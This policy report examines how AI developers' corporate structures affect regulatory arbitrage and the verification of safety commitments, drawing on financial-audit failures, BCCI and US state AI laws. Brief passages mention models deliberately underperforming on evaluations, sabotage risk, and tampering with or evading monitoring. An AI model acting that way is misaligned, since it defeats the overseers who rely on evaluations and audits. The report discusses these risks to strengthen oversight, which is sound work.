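In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. The same corporate group owned both Grok and X, but which rules applied depended mainly on where people used Grok.

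The European Commission investigated Grok as a feature of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The act can also apply to a chatbot directly. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has placed ChatGPT under the act's extra rules for the largest services. Those rules could presumably apply to xAI's separate Grok app too if it had enough European users. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect at the start of December 2026, covers the tool itself, so it should apply wherever xAI offers it.

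In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. The law behind the case, the Online Safety Act, was designed mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. It is less suited to an image that someone makes in xAI's own app and never posts.

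A group could exploit that difference by moving a risky feature from a social network to a separate app, without creating a new company. The Grok case suggests that product boundaries can matter as much as boundaries between legal entities. It also supports a simpler explanation for weak oversight, which is too little enforcement of existing rules. Vergnolle raises this possibility by asking whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

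When a company moves its headquarters abroad, the country it left may still claim authority over it. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad.

Manus only loosely resembles a developer avoiding a safety law. It built its agents on other companies' models, and China was concerned about losing technology. The company also moved staff, so the change was partly substantive. The file-sharing service Kazaa is a clearer example of arbitrage between countries. After litigation in the Netherlands, its founders sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

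### Has any frontier developer done this?

No frontier developer is known to have restructured to escape an AI safety law, which is a serious objection to treating arbitrage as a present obstacle to oversight. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it took on new commitments to two attorneys general. SpaceX had tax, debt and liability reasons for keeping xAI as a subsidiary, and xAI remained subject to SB 53. Anthropic's unusual share classes determine who controls the company but do not change its duties under the law.

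Developers also have little to gain at the moment from restructuring to avoid SB 53. A large developer that breaks the law risks at most $1 million per violation, and reorganising a major company could easily cost more than that in legal fees. The biggest groups cannot get below the law's $500 million revenue threshold. SpaceX, for example, would pass it in less than two weeks on what Anthropic alone has agreed to pay for computing power.

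Pollman offers two more reasons why technology companies engage in less arbitrage than they could. Laws come bundled with other things a company needs, so a developer that left a place to avoid one rule might also lose access to engineers, investors and customers. A company that is too aggressive can also lose public support. London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because of Greyball, and granted a shorter one the next year only after Uber accepted conditions that included an independent board for its British business. This pressure works only if the public can see what a company is doing, and a transfer of staff or contracts between two subsidiaries is easy to miss.

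The lack of cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for an older law, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Facebook did rearrange duties among its affiliates when the stakes were higher. Before Europe's strict privacy law took effect in 2018, it changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. AI developers would have a stronger reason to try something similar if states added costly audits or fines based on revenue.

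## Whether auditors, boards and governments can verify safety commitments

A law that covers the right company, or a voluntary promise by that company, achieves little if nobody can check whether the company complies. Suppose Larkspur promises in its safety framework not to release a model until staff have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. An outsider needs five things to check whether Larkspur kept that promise, and separate legal entities could interfere with each of them.

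| What the outsider needs | What that means at Larkspur | How separate entities could interfere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precise claim | A named test, a pass mark and a definition of "release" | "Larkspur" could mean Research or the whole group, and licensing a model to Access may or may not count as a release |
| An entity bound by the claim | A company that must keep the promise | Research wrote the framework, but Holdings decides when to release |
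| Evidence | Test results and a record of the decision | Research has the results, Holdings has the minutes and Compute has the logs of what ran on its machines |
| Access to the evidence | A right to see files and question staff | A right to see Research's files may not extend to those of Holdings or Compute |
| Power to act on a failure | A fine, a court order or a refusal to certify | A penalty may fall on Research when Holdings made the decision |

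Larkspur could remove most of these difficulties itself by having Holdings adopt the framework for the whole group and order all four companies to open their files. The separation hinders verification most when the group doesn't want to cooperate, or when an outsider doesn't know that another company has the relevant records. Financial auditors have worked with corporate groups for much longer than AI evaluators have, so the rules and failures of financial auditing are a useful guide.

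### How auditors divide up a group

One firm rarely does all the work of auditing a large group. Many countries follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022). Under this standard, a group auditor plans the audit and signs the opinion, while component auditors examine parts of the group. If Larkspur had a sales company in Brazil, a Brazilian firm might examine its books and report to the group auditor in the United States.

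The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The group's management agrees to provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to people anywhere in the group.
2. The group auditor divides the group into components. A component can be a legal entity, but it can also be a function. An auditor could treat all of Larkspur's safety testing as one component even if the testers worked for different companies.
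3. Component auditors report significant errors, weak controls, lawbreaking and suspected fraud. If their work is inadequate, the group auditor arranges more.
4. The group auditor checks that the accounts include every entity they should. This can be one of the hardest judgments in an audit, as Meta's auditor found with Hyperion.

The partner who leads the audit remains responsible for all of it, and the published opinion normally doesn't mention the component auditors. If management restricts access so much that the auditor could not give an opinion, the auditor must turn down the job or resign. Where the law forbids that, the auditor must state publicly that it can't give an opinion. These are powerful threats because a listed company has to publish audited accounts.

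Dividing the work still creates risks. A component auditor may miss an error, and the group auditor may not notice. Small errors in several components can also add up to a large one, so the group auditor must tolerate less error in each component than in the group as a whole. Safety problems can accumulate in the same way. If Research shortened a test and Access loosened a filter, each change might look minor to someone who saw only that one.

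### Parmalat and FTX

The Italian dairy group Parmalat shows how an audit split between two firms can fail. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited the group until 1999, when Italian rules required a change of auditor and Deloitte took over. Grant Thornton kept auditing some subsidiaries, including Bonlat in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's books showed nearly €4 billion in an account at Bank of America. In December 2003 the bank said the account did not exist. Someone had forged the letter confirming the account, and Parmalat was insolvent within days.

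The false asset was in a subsidiary that the group auditor did not examine itself, so the structure helped to hide it. But the fraud also relied on a forged letter, which a company with no subsidiaries could also have produced, and which an auditor could have exposed by contacting the bank independently.

No single firm had audited all of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The company had more than a hundred entities, which its new chief executive, John Ray, sorted into four groups in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. One accounting firm had audited the American exchange and another had audited the international one. No one had audited the accounts of Alameda, an affiliated trading firm that had taken billions of dollars of customers' money.

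FTX's poor records were at least as big a problem. Ray wrote that the group had no accurate list of its bank accounts and that many of its entities had never held a board meeting. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, often used messaging apps that automatically deleted his messages. A single auditor for the whole group could not have examined records that did not exist, but should have refused to sign the accounts.

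An AI developer could have a similar gap without any fraud. One firm might evaluate the model that Research trained and another might review the safeguards at Access, while nobody checked that Access was selling the same model.

### Whether complex groups get worse audits

Famous frauds are poor evidence about ordinary audits. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to disclose which other firms, known as component auditors, helped them audit a listed company. *The use and characteristics of component auditors* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) used these disclosures to study 3,675 companies. About 38% of the audits involved at least one foreign component auditor, and in those audits the component auditors did 18% of the work on average. Large companies with many foreign subsidiaries and lines of business were the most likely to need them.

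Using component auditors did not by itself make a company more likely to restate its accounts, meaning to correct them after publication. But among audits that used them, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in their share of the hours was associated with a 54% higher likelihood of a restatement. Only 5.6% of all the companies restated, so even at the higher share, most of these audits had no known failure. The association was also statistically weaker in a comparison limited to closely matched companies.

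The extra restatements came mostly from component auditors that had few qualified accountants, had no experience in the client's industry, or worked in distant time zones or in countries where few people speak English well. More competent firms largely overcame the problems of distance and language. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, reports that a later version of the study found the same general pattern in 7,582 annual audits.

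Other research is more favourable to component auditors. *Do Foreign Component Auditors Harm Financial Reporting Quality?* compares similar foreign subsidiaries of American companies and finds better reporting where the group's auditor brought in a component auditor. *Concerted efforts* uses Chinese data and finds that audit quality improves as component auditors become more involved. These findings can be consistent with those of Burke and colleagues, because a local auditor may improve the check on one subsidiary even if a group that needs a lot of local work may be harder to audit as a whole.

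Some failures start in a subsidiary and spread to the group's accounts. According to *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, the American audit regulator punished partners at PwC Brazil and Deloitte Mexico for failed audits of subsidiaries of Sara Lee and EZCORP, and both groups had to restate their accounts. There is also some evidence that parents exploit weaker scrutiny of subsidiaries. Scimeca's doctoral thesis on listed groups finds that a parent's choice of where to manipulate earnings depends partly on whether detection is less likely in a subsidiary than in the parent itself.

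Splitting an audit between firms therefore seems to do moderate harm, though how much depends heavily on who does the work. That is encouraging for AI, but financial auditors have standards, legal backing and a long history, and AI safety auditors have very little of any of these.

### Audits of AI safety

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of AI models had only the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and some developers didn't name these evaluators. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid much less attention to how developers made decisions.

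Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits. He and his colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, an organisation chart and written statements by the company | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
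| 2 | Months | More of the model's workings, computing records, decision records and staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

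The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In an early example of level 1, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible in January 2026, but the proposal suggests that they might become feasible during 2027 with enough investment.

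The proposal deals well with developers' internal use of models. It argues that an audit should cover the whole company, because a developer can have a well-guarded public product and a riskier research model that only its staff use. Auditors would examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. At Larkspur, they would need to examine Research and Access for the models, Compute for the hardware and Holdings for the decisions, so an auditor with access only to Research could not complete the audit.

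The proposal is less clear about affiliates. Brundage and colleagues use "developer" and "company" interchangeably and acknowledge that this is imprecise. If Research hired an auditor, their definition would not settle whether the audit had to include Compute. At level 1 the auditor would also rely on Larkspur's own organisation chart. The contract could settle the audit's scope by defining the audited company as Holdings and everything it controls.

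A lead auditor could hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, but would take responsibility for the whole audit, much as a group auditor does under the financial standard. According to the proposal, a lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help prevent this.

### Illinois's audit requirement

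In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking developers to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work.

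An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues say has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

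The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks and related disclosures, and must explain any significant departures. Three features of the law determine how much of a group like Larkspur the audit would cover.

As in California and New York, affiliates have no duties of their own, so at Larkspur only Research would have to hire an auditor. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which isn't limited to the developer's own files, so an auditor could ask for Compute's logs. If Compute refused, the state would probably have to act against Research, unless it could show that the two companies were acting in concert and so counted as one developer.

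The audit clearly covers internal use. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework to explain how the developer manages the risks of models it uses internally. The same section requires the developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

The audit partly covers contractors, because the auditor must assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make employees and contractors follow the rules. An affiliate that works under contract should count as a contractor, so if engineers employed by Access build safety filters for Research, the auditor could examine how Research supervises them.

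The audit does not cover the law's deadlines for reporting safety incidents or its protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor would check whether Research had a procedure for responding to incidents, but would not necessarily check whether it had reported every incident to the state within 72 hours.

The public and state officials will also see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law also describes this as access "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying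 and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

A more basic limitation is that developers write the frameworks that auditors will judge them against. If Larkspur promised only to "consider" the results of a biological weapons test, it could do nothing about an alarming result and still pass the audit.

### What reaches a parent's board

Directors can ask for almost any document in their company, so they are potentially the best-informed overseers. As part of their duty of loyalty, they must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case.

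A 2019 case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, shows what the duty involves. Listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to a stockholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was essential to the company's business. A court could also find that model safety is essential to an AI developer's business.

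The duty is still a weak check. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, so directors who set up a mediocre reporting system and pay some attention to it usually avoid liability. Stockholders bring these suits, normally after the harm has happened.

With more corporate layers, bad news must pass through more people to reach the top. A tester at Research may tell a manager, who tells Research's directors, who tell an executive at Holdings, who decides what Holdings' board needs to know. Illinois requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for safety warnings and to share the warnings with their officers and directors every quarter. At Larkspur, the directors in question are Research's, and the provision doesn't require anyone to tell Holdings' board, which makes the final decision on releases. The financial auditing standard is better on this point because it requires the group auditor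 to tell the people who govern the whole group about suspected fraud by management and any limits on the auditor's access. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware also addresses the problem by giving the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee the information that the company's directors receive.

The OpenAI Startup Fund is the clearest case of an AI developer's directors reportedly not knowing about part of the company's structure. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. In February 2024, Axios reported that the fund legally belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and not to OpenAI. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said he had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

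OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in Altman's name as a temporary arrangement because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. It transferred control to another manager of the fund in March 2024. In response to Toner's wider criticisms, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, cited an outside law firm's review, which found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety. These responses do not establish what the directors knew about the fund.

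The case suggests that corporate structure can mislead even insiders. OpenAI did not own the fund that carried its name, so a director checking a list of the company's subsidiaries would not have found it. But the fund held investments, not models or test results, and it mattered to safety mainly because directors needed to know whether the chief executive had conflicts of interest. Toner also said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. That complaint is more relevant to safety, but it involved no extra legal entity.

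### What officials can demand

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly entitle officials to documents that the developer writes, such as incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither law gives officials a specific right to enter a laboratory, test an unreleased model or interview the staff. Officials must therefore trust that a summary matches the underlying test results, that the developer has reported every incident, and that there is no dangerous model they haven't heard about.

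Illinois will also require ownership statements like New York's. A developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5% if it or its ultimate parent is private, but only those with at least 50% if it or its parent is publicly traded. A listed developer with no majority owner might therefore name nobody.

The list also covers only a company's owners. Larkspur Research would name Holdings, but the laws do not specifically require it to name its sister companies, Access and Compute. Officials could fix this fairly easily, because both laws say the statement must contain all the information officials require. The New York State Senate's text also allows the state's AI office to consider further reporting requirements, including on what happens after an incident. A rule requiring a chart of affiliates, with each one's role in training, testing and selling models, would probably clarify a group's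 structure more than anything now in the statutes.

State attorneys general can go further and subpoena several entities in a group at once. They usually need some reason to suspect a problem first, and a developer can resist, as California alleges OpenAI did.

Employees can tell officials what a developer has left out of its reports. California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Officials in New York may therefore have to rely more on what developers choose to report.

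### Structure compared with the other obstacles

One way to test whether corporate structure matters beside the other obstacles is to imagine that Larkspur merged its four entities into a single company. An outsider would no longer have to work out which entity made a promise or where the evidence was. The other difficulties would mostly remain:

| Obstacle | Would it remain in a single company? |
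| --- | --- |
| Trade secrecy and redaction | Yes |
| Vague commitments | Yes, apart from doubts about which entity made them |
| Too few qualified auditors | Yes |
| Immature tests | Yes |
| No right of access | Yes, but a right would be easier to write |
| Duties and evidence in different entities | No |

The shortage of auditors is serious. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Financial auditors often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors might struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

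The tests are also unreliable. Models may have seen the questions during training, or may deliberately perform badly, and a developer can change a product soon after an evaluation. An auditor with access to every entity at Larkspur still could not prove that a model was safe.

Secrecy makes nearly every kind of check harder. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many developers reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify their claims, and that regulators may not know about models a developer uses internally. The paper's main remedy is better documentation, which would help whatever a company's structure, although the documents would have to cover the right entities.

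In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used only public evidence to score 16 companies on whether they had kept their promises to the American government. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could score zero because it had done nothing or because it had published nothing about what it did. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can confirm, and the most obvious reason for the low scores is a lack of disclosure.

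Vague wording contributed to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a transparency promise made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments. They disagreed partly about whether making an "experimental" version available counted as a release, but not about which Google entity had made the promise.

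Few of the known disputes about AI developers' commitments stem from entity structure. In its case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company withheld information. Anthropic's trust could have filled the vacant seat on the company's board at any time. The Startup Fund is the exception, and that dispute concerned a chief executive's independence, not a safety test. On this evidence, the fourth premise is a weak description of the present. Secrecy and the lack of a right of access obstruct verification much more than the number or arrangement of legal entities.

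The evidence is biased, however, because nobody can count failures that remain hidden. Parmalat's split audit seemed to work for years, until a bank denied that an account existed. Outsiders have also had so little access to AI developers that they have rarely reached the point where boundaries between entities could stop them. That may change in 2028, when auditors in Illinois gain a legal right to see a developer's files and have to establish which companies' files that right covers.

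## Rules that apply to the whole group

If the law treated all four Larkspur companies as one, an auditor in Illinois would not need to ask which company's files it covers. This approach is called enterprise responsibility. Whereas entity responsibility makes each company answer only for itself, enterprise responsibility allows what one company knows, earns or owes to count against the others in its group.

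A law can treat a corporate group as one unit for some purposes and as separate companies for others. It can add up the group's revenue to decide who is covered, require the parent to report on every subsidiary, base fines on the group's income, or make the companies liable for each other's debts. Only the last ends limited liability within the group. California's SB 53 does just the first, counting affiliates' revenue but putting the duties on the developer alone.

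Several fields of law began by holding each company separately responsible, then added rules for whole groups when companies found it too easy to escape responsibility. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites labour law, bankruptcy and banking. The main American law against job discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees. A restaurant owner with 20 could put ten in each of two companies, but under the "integrated enterprise" test a court can count the two as one employer if they share owners, managers, operations and control over staff. In bankruptcy, a court can pool the assets and debts of several affiliates, but courts rarely do this because creditors of the healthiest affiliate then get less.

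Banking has some of the strongest group rules, and many of them followed the failure of a single bank.

### The collapse of BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. According to a House of Commons debate on the case, *HC Deb 06 November 1992 vol 213 cc523-94* (1992), the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, the Cayman bank had 63 in 28, and other subsidiaries and affiliates ran another 255 offices.

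Three governments could have supervised the whole group. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report, explains why none did:

- Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole because the companies registered there did no banking there.
- The Cayman Islands attracted banks by not regulating them.
- Britain had BCCI's headquarters, but the Bank of England considered it a foreign bank and left it to the other two.

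BCCI also divided its audit between Ernst & Whinney, which examined the Luxembourg side, and Price Waterhouse, which examined the Cayman bank. Neither had the right to audit the whole group. If the Cayman bank recorded a loan to an affiliate in Luxembourg, an auditor needed both sets of books to check that the money existed and that the loan could be repaid.

BCCI's managers largely ignored these legal boundaries, although outsiders had to work within them. *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the Senate report, states that the bank's liquidators found it had in several respects "conducted its affairs as a single entity".

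In the 1970s John Heimann, then New York's chief banking regulator, found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts. He stopped a man backed by BCCI from buying a New York bank, without having to prove fraud. But in Britain, a 1979 law let officials rely on a foreign authority's approval, and they gave BCCI a limited licence to take deposits.

BCCI later bought American banks through people who posed as the real owners. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved one such purchase after the supposed buyers and their lawyers falsely said that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it. Even a complete chart of BCCI's official subsidiaries would not have revealed its ownership of these banks.

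The frauds began to come out only in BCCI's last years, after Price Waterhouse took over the worldwide audit and regulators from several countries formed a joint group to supervise the bank. In early 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that it had found evidence of fraud.

The Bank of England then tried to keep BCCI operating. It withheld information from the Federal Reserve, delaying a full American investigation by about eight months. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family were the main shareholders. It also tentatively agreed to split BCCI into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, though it knew that a divided structure had helped BCCI avoid supervision.

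It changed its mind in June 1991. Price Waterhouse had reported that nobody could tell how far the frauds extended, and Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was close to bringing charges. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, with about $16 billion on its books.

BCCI is the clearest known case of a corporate structure defeating oversight. *The BCCI Affair*, the Senate report's summary, concludes that Abedi designed the structure to evade regulation. This limits the comparison with AI, because no evidence suggests that any frontier developer chose its structure for that purpose. Structure also can't explain why the Bank of England hesitated to act during BCCI's last fifteen months, when it knew about the fraud.

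### What bank supervisors changed

Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led Britain's inquiry, thought the most important lesson was to outlaw group structures that deny supervisors a clear view of the business. In his opinion, supervisors in 1979 were already obliged to refuse a group a licence if they could not find out how it did business.

International supervisors responded within a year of the closure. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four principles:

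1. One home authority supervises the whole group. It must receive consolidated information, check it, and be able to prevent structures that hinder supervision.
2. A bank needs permission from both its home country and the host country before it opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority can collect information from the foreign offices.
4. If these conditions aren't met, the host country can keep the bank out or take on the job of supervising the local office itself.

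The standards were commitments between supervisors and were difficult to put into practice. Four years later the Basle Committee (1996) published 29 recommendations for overcoming the problems.

The European Union wrote similar ideas into law in 1995, in what Britain's Financial Conduct Authority calls the *Post-BCCI Directive*. The rule is now in *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013). Authorities may license a bank only if its close links with other companies or people "do not prevent the effective exercise of their supervisory functions". They must also refuse if a linked company is governed by the laws of a non-EU country and those laws would hinder supervision. A bank must have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's arrangement of being registered in Luxembourg and managed from London.

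A European bank supervisor has to decide only whether a group's structure prevents supervision, not why the group chose it, and can do so before anyone suffers harm. California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a court to find that a group had arranged itself "purposely and unreasonably" to limit liability.

The rule works because nobody can run a bank without a licence, but American states do not license AI developers. The nearest equivalent is *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The section does not expressly let officials reject a statement because they can't follow the company's structure. That power would be valuable against a developer that resembled BCCI. But it would also give officials wide discretion to delay a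 product, and they could easily mistake an unfamiliar structure, such as Anthropic's trust, for an obstructive one.

### Whether living wills simplified banks

After the 2008 crisis, American law required large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how each bank could go through bankruptcy without badly damaging the financial system. A plan identifies the bank's "material entities", the companies critical to its operations, and regulators can demand changes.

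Among the 50 largest American bank groups, the median number of subsidiaries fell from 84 in 2007 to 42.5 in 2017, and the maximum fell from over 2,800 to 1,335, according to Liberty Street Economics (2018), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The groups also narrowed the range of industries they operated in, but by less. Living wills may have contributed, but banks had other reasons to shrink after the crisis, and the 50 largest groups in 2017 were not all the same as in 2007.

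Researchers who studied the plans themselves saw less progress. The OFR (2016), a research office in the US Treasury, examined the public parts of living wills and found that the largest banks had not become less complex or less interconnected. Most subsidiaries were four to six layers below the parent and some were as many as 20, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulator*. Roland (2016) reported in *Four banks didn't cut any units despite US 'living will' requests* that four banks, including State Street, eliminated no major subsidiaries between 2013 and 2014 even after regulators asked them to simplify. However, one year is a short time to reorganise a bank.

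The number of material entities barely changed later either. The eight most important American banks listed 170 in 2017 and 166 in 2019, according to *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*. Banks seem to have cut many minor subsidiaries and kept most of the important ones.

A bank can become easier to wind up without becoming much simpler. Most large American banks plan for only the top holding company to enter bankruptcy, while the subsidiaries keep operating. That would avoid the 75 or more separate proceedings that followed Lehman's collapse. The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body that monitors the financial system, concluded that the wider reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits to society.

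A living will for an AI developer could set out who would protect the models if the money ran out, which ordinary safety frameworks may leave out. If Larkspur Holdings went bankrupt and Compute's lenders took over the data centre, the plan would have to cover who would keep paying the security staff, whether the lenders could reach the models stored on the machines, and who could buy those models. Writing it would take lawyers and engineers some months, and regulators might struggle to judge it. The banking evidence suggests that the plan would be more useful for showing how the group is structured than for simplifying it.

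### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is closer to enterprise responsibility than its name, "entity-based regulation", suggests. They use "entity" to mean a business, or in some cases a closely related group of companies, rather than a single AI model or a particular use of one. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

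They argue that a model's properties are a poor trigger for regulation. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. The threshold could also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

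Regulating the whole developer would cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. It could also close some of the gaps between Larkspur's companies, such as the uncertainty over whether licensing a model to Access triggers the duty to publish safety information. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they have found, including in models still in training. Larkspur would then have to report whether or not Research had licensed anything to Access.

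The sample wording, however, refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't add affiliates' spending together. If Research spent $700 million a year and a new sister company spent $600 million, neither would reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this problem and reply that courts can use veil piercing or the tests from labour law, bankruptcy and banking. They add that an attempt to evade the law would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

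Officials would probably notice, but a court case could take years. It would be simpler for the statute to count affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does with revenue. The law should also require the parent to ensure compliance throughout the group, because Research can't order Holdings to hand over the minutes of a release decision.

The cost of these rules depends almost entirely on the duties they impose. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but do not choose among them. A $1 billion threshold would exempt small companies from all of these duties.

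That exemption also raises the main objection, which is that a developer that spends less and is some way behind the frontier might still produce a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers computing thresholds for now, combined with other measures. Spending thresholds and capability tests could be used together, with spending determining which developers must have good security and report regularly, and the tests determining which models need extra safeguards, whoever made them.

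A group-wide duty can leave useful separation between companies intact. Larkspur Compute could still borrow against its data centre, because a duty to provide records wouldn't make it liable for Research's debts. But if lawmakers made one chief executive responsible for safety across OpenAI's group, they could weaken the nonprofit committee that can overrule that executive.

### Ownership disclosure in New York

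In New York's ownership statement, a private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly listed developer must name only owners of at least 50%. All developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes.

The rule may reveal little about a listed company such as Anthropic. The statute refers to a 50% "interest" without saying whether that means votes or equity. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, its founders' company will have 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits, so it may not count as holding such an interest.

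| Who has power at Anthropic | Would it be on the list if "interest" means equity? | Would it be on the list if "interest" means votes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founders' company | No | Yes |
| Each founder | No | Probably not, because no single founder directs the vote |
| The trust that elects most of the directors | No | Probably not, because its share doesn't carry half of the general vote |

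Under the first reading, Anthropic could lawfully submit a blank list. Under the second, officials would learn the name of a holding company but not who makes its decisions, and they might learn nothing about the trust.

The rule works better for private companies, but it still measures ownership, not control. As long as OpenAI is private, it would have to list its nonprofit parent, with about 26%, and Microsoft, with about 27%. A reader who saw only those figures would think Microsoft had slightly more power, even though only the nonprofit can appoint the directors.

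The gap does limited harm for listed companies, because federal securities rules already require them to publicly disclose their large shareholders and voting arrangements. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' share and the trust in detail. An official who relied on New York's form alone could be badly misled, but also reading the prospectus would prevent this.

Better wording would require every large developer to name anyone who can appoint or remove a majority of its directors, or block a major decision, regardless of how much of the company that person owns. Another simple improvement would be to follow European bank law, which requires a bank with no large shareholders to name its 20 largest, so it can never submit a blank list.

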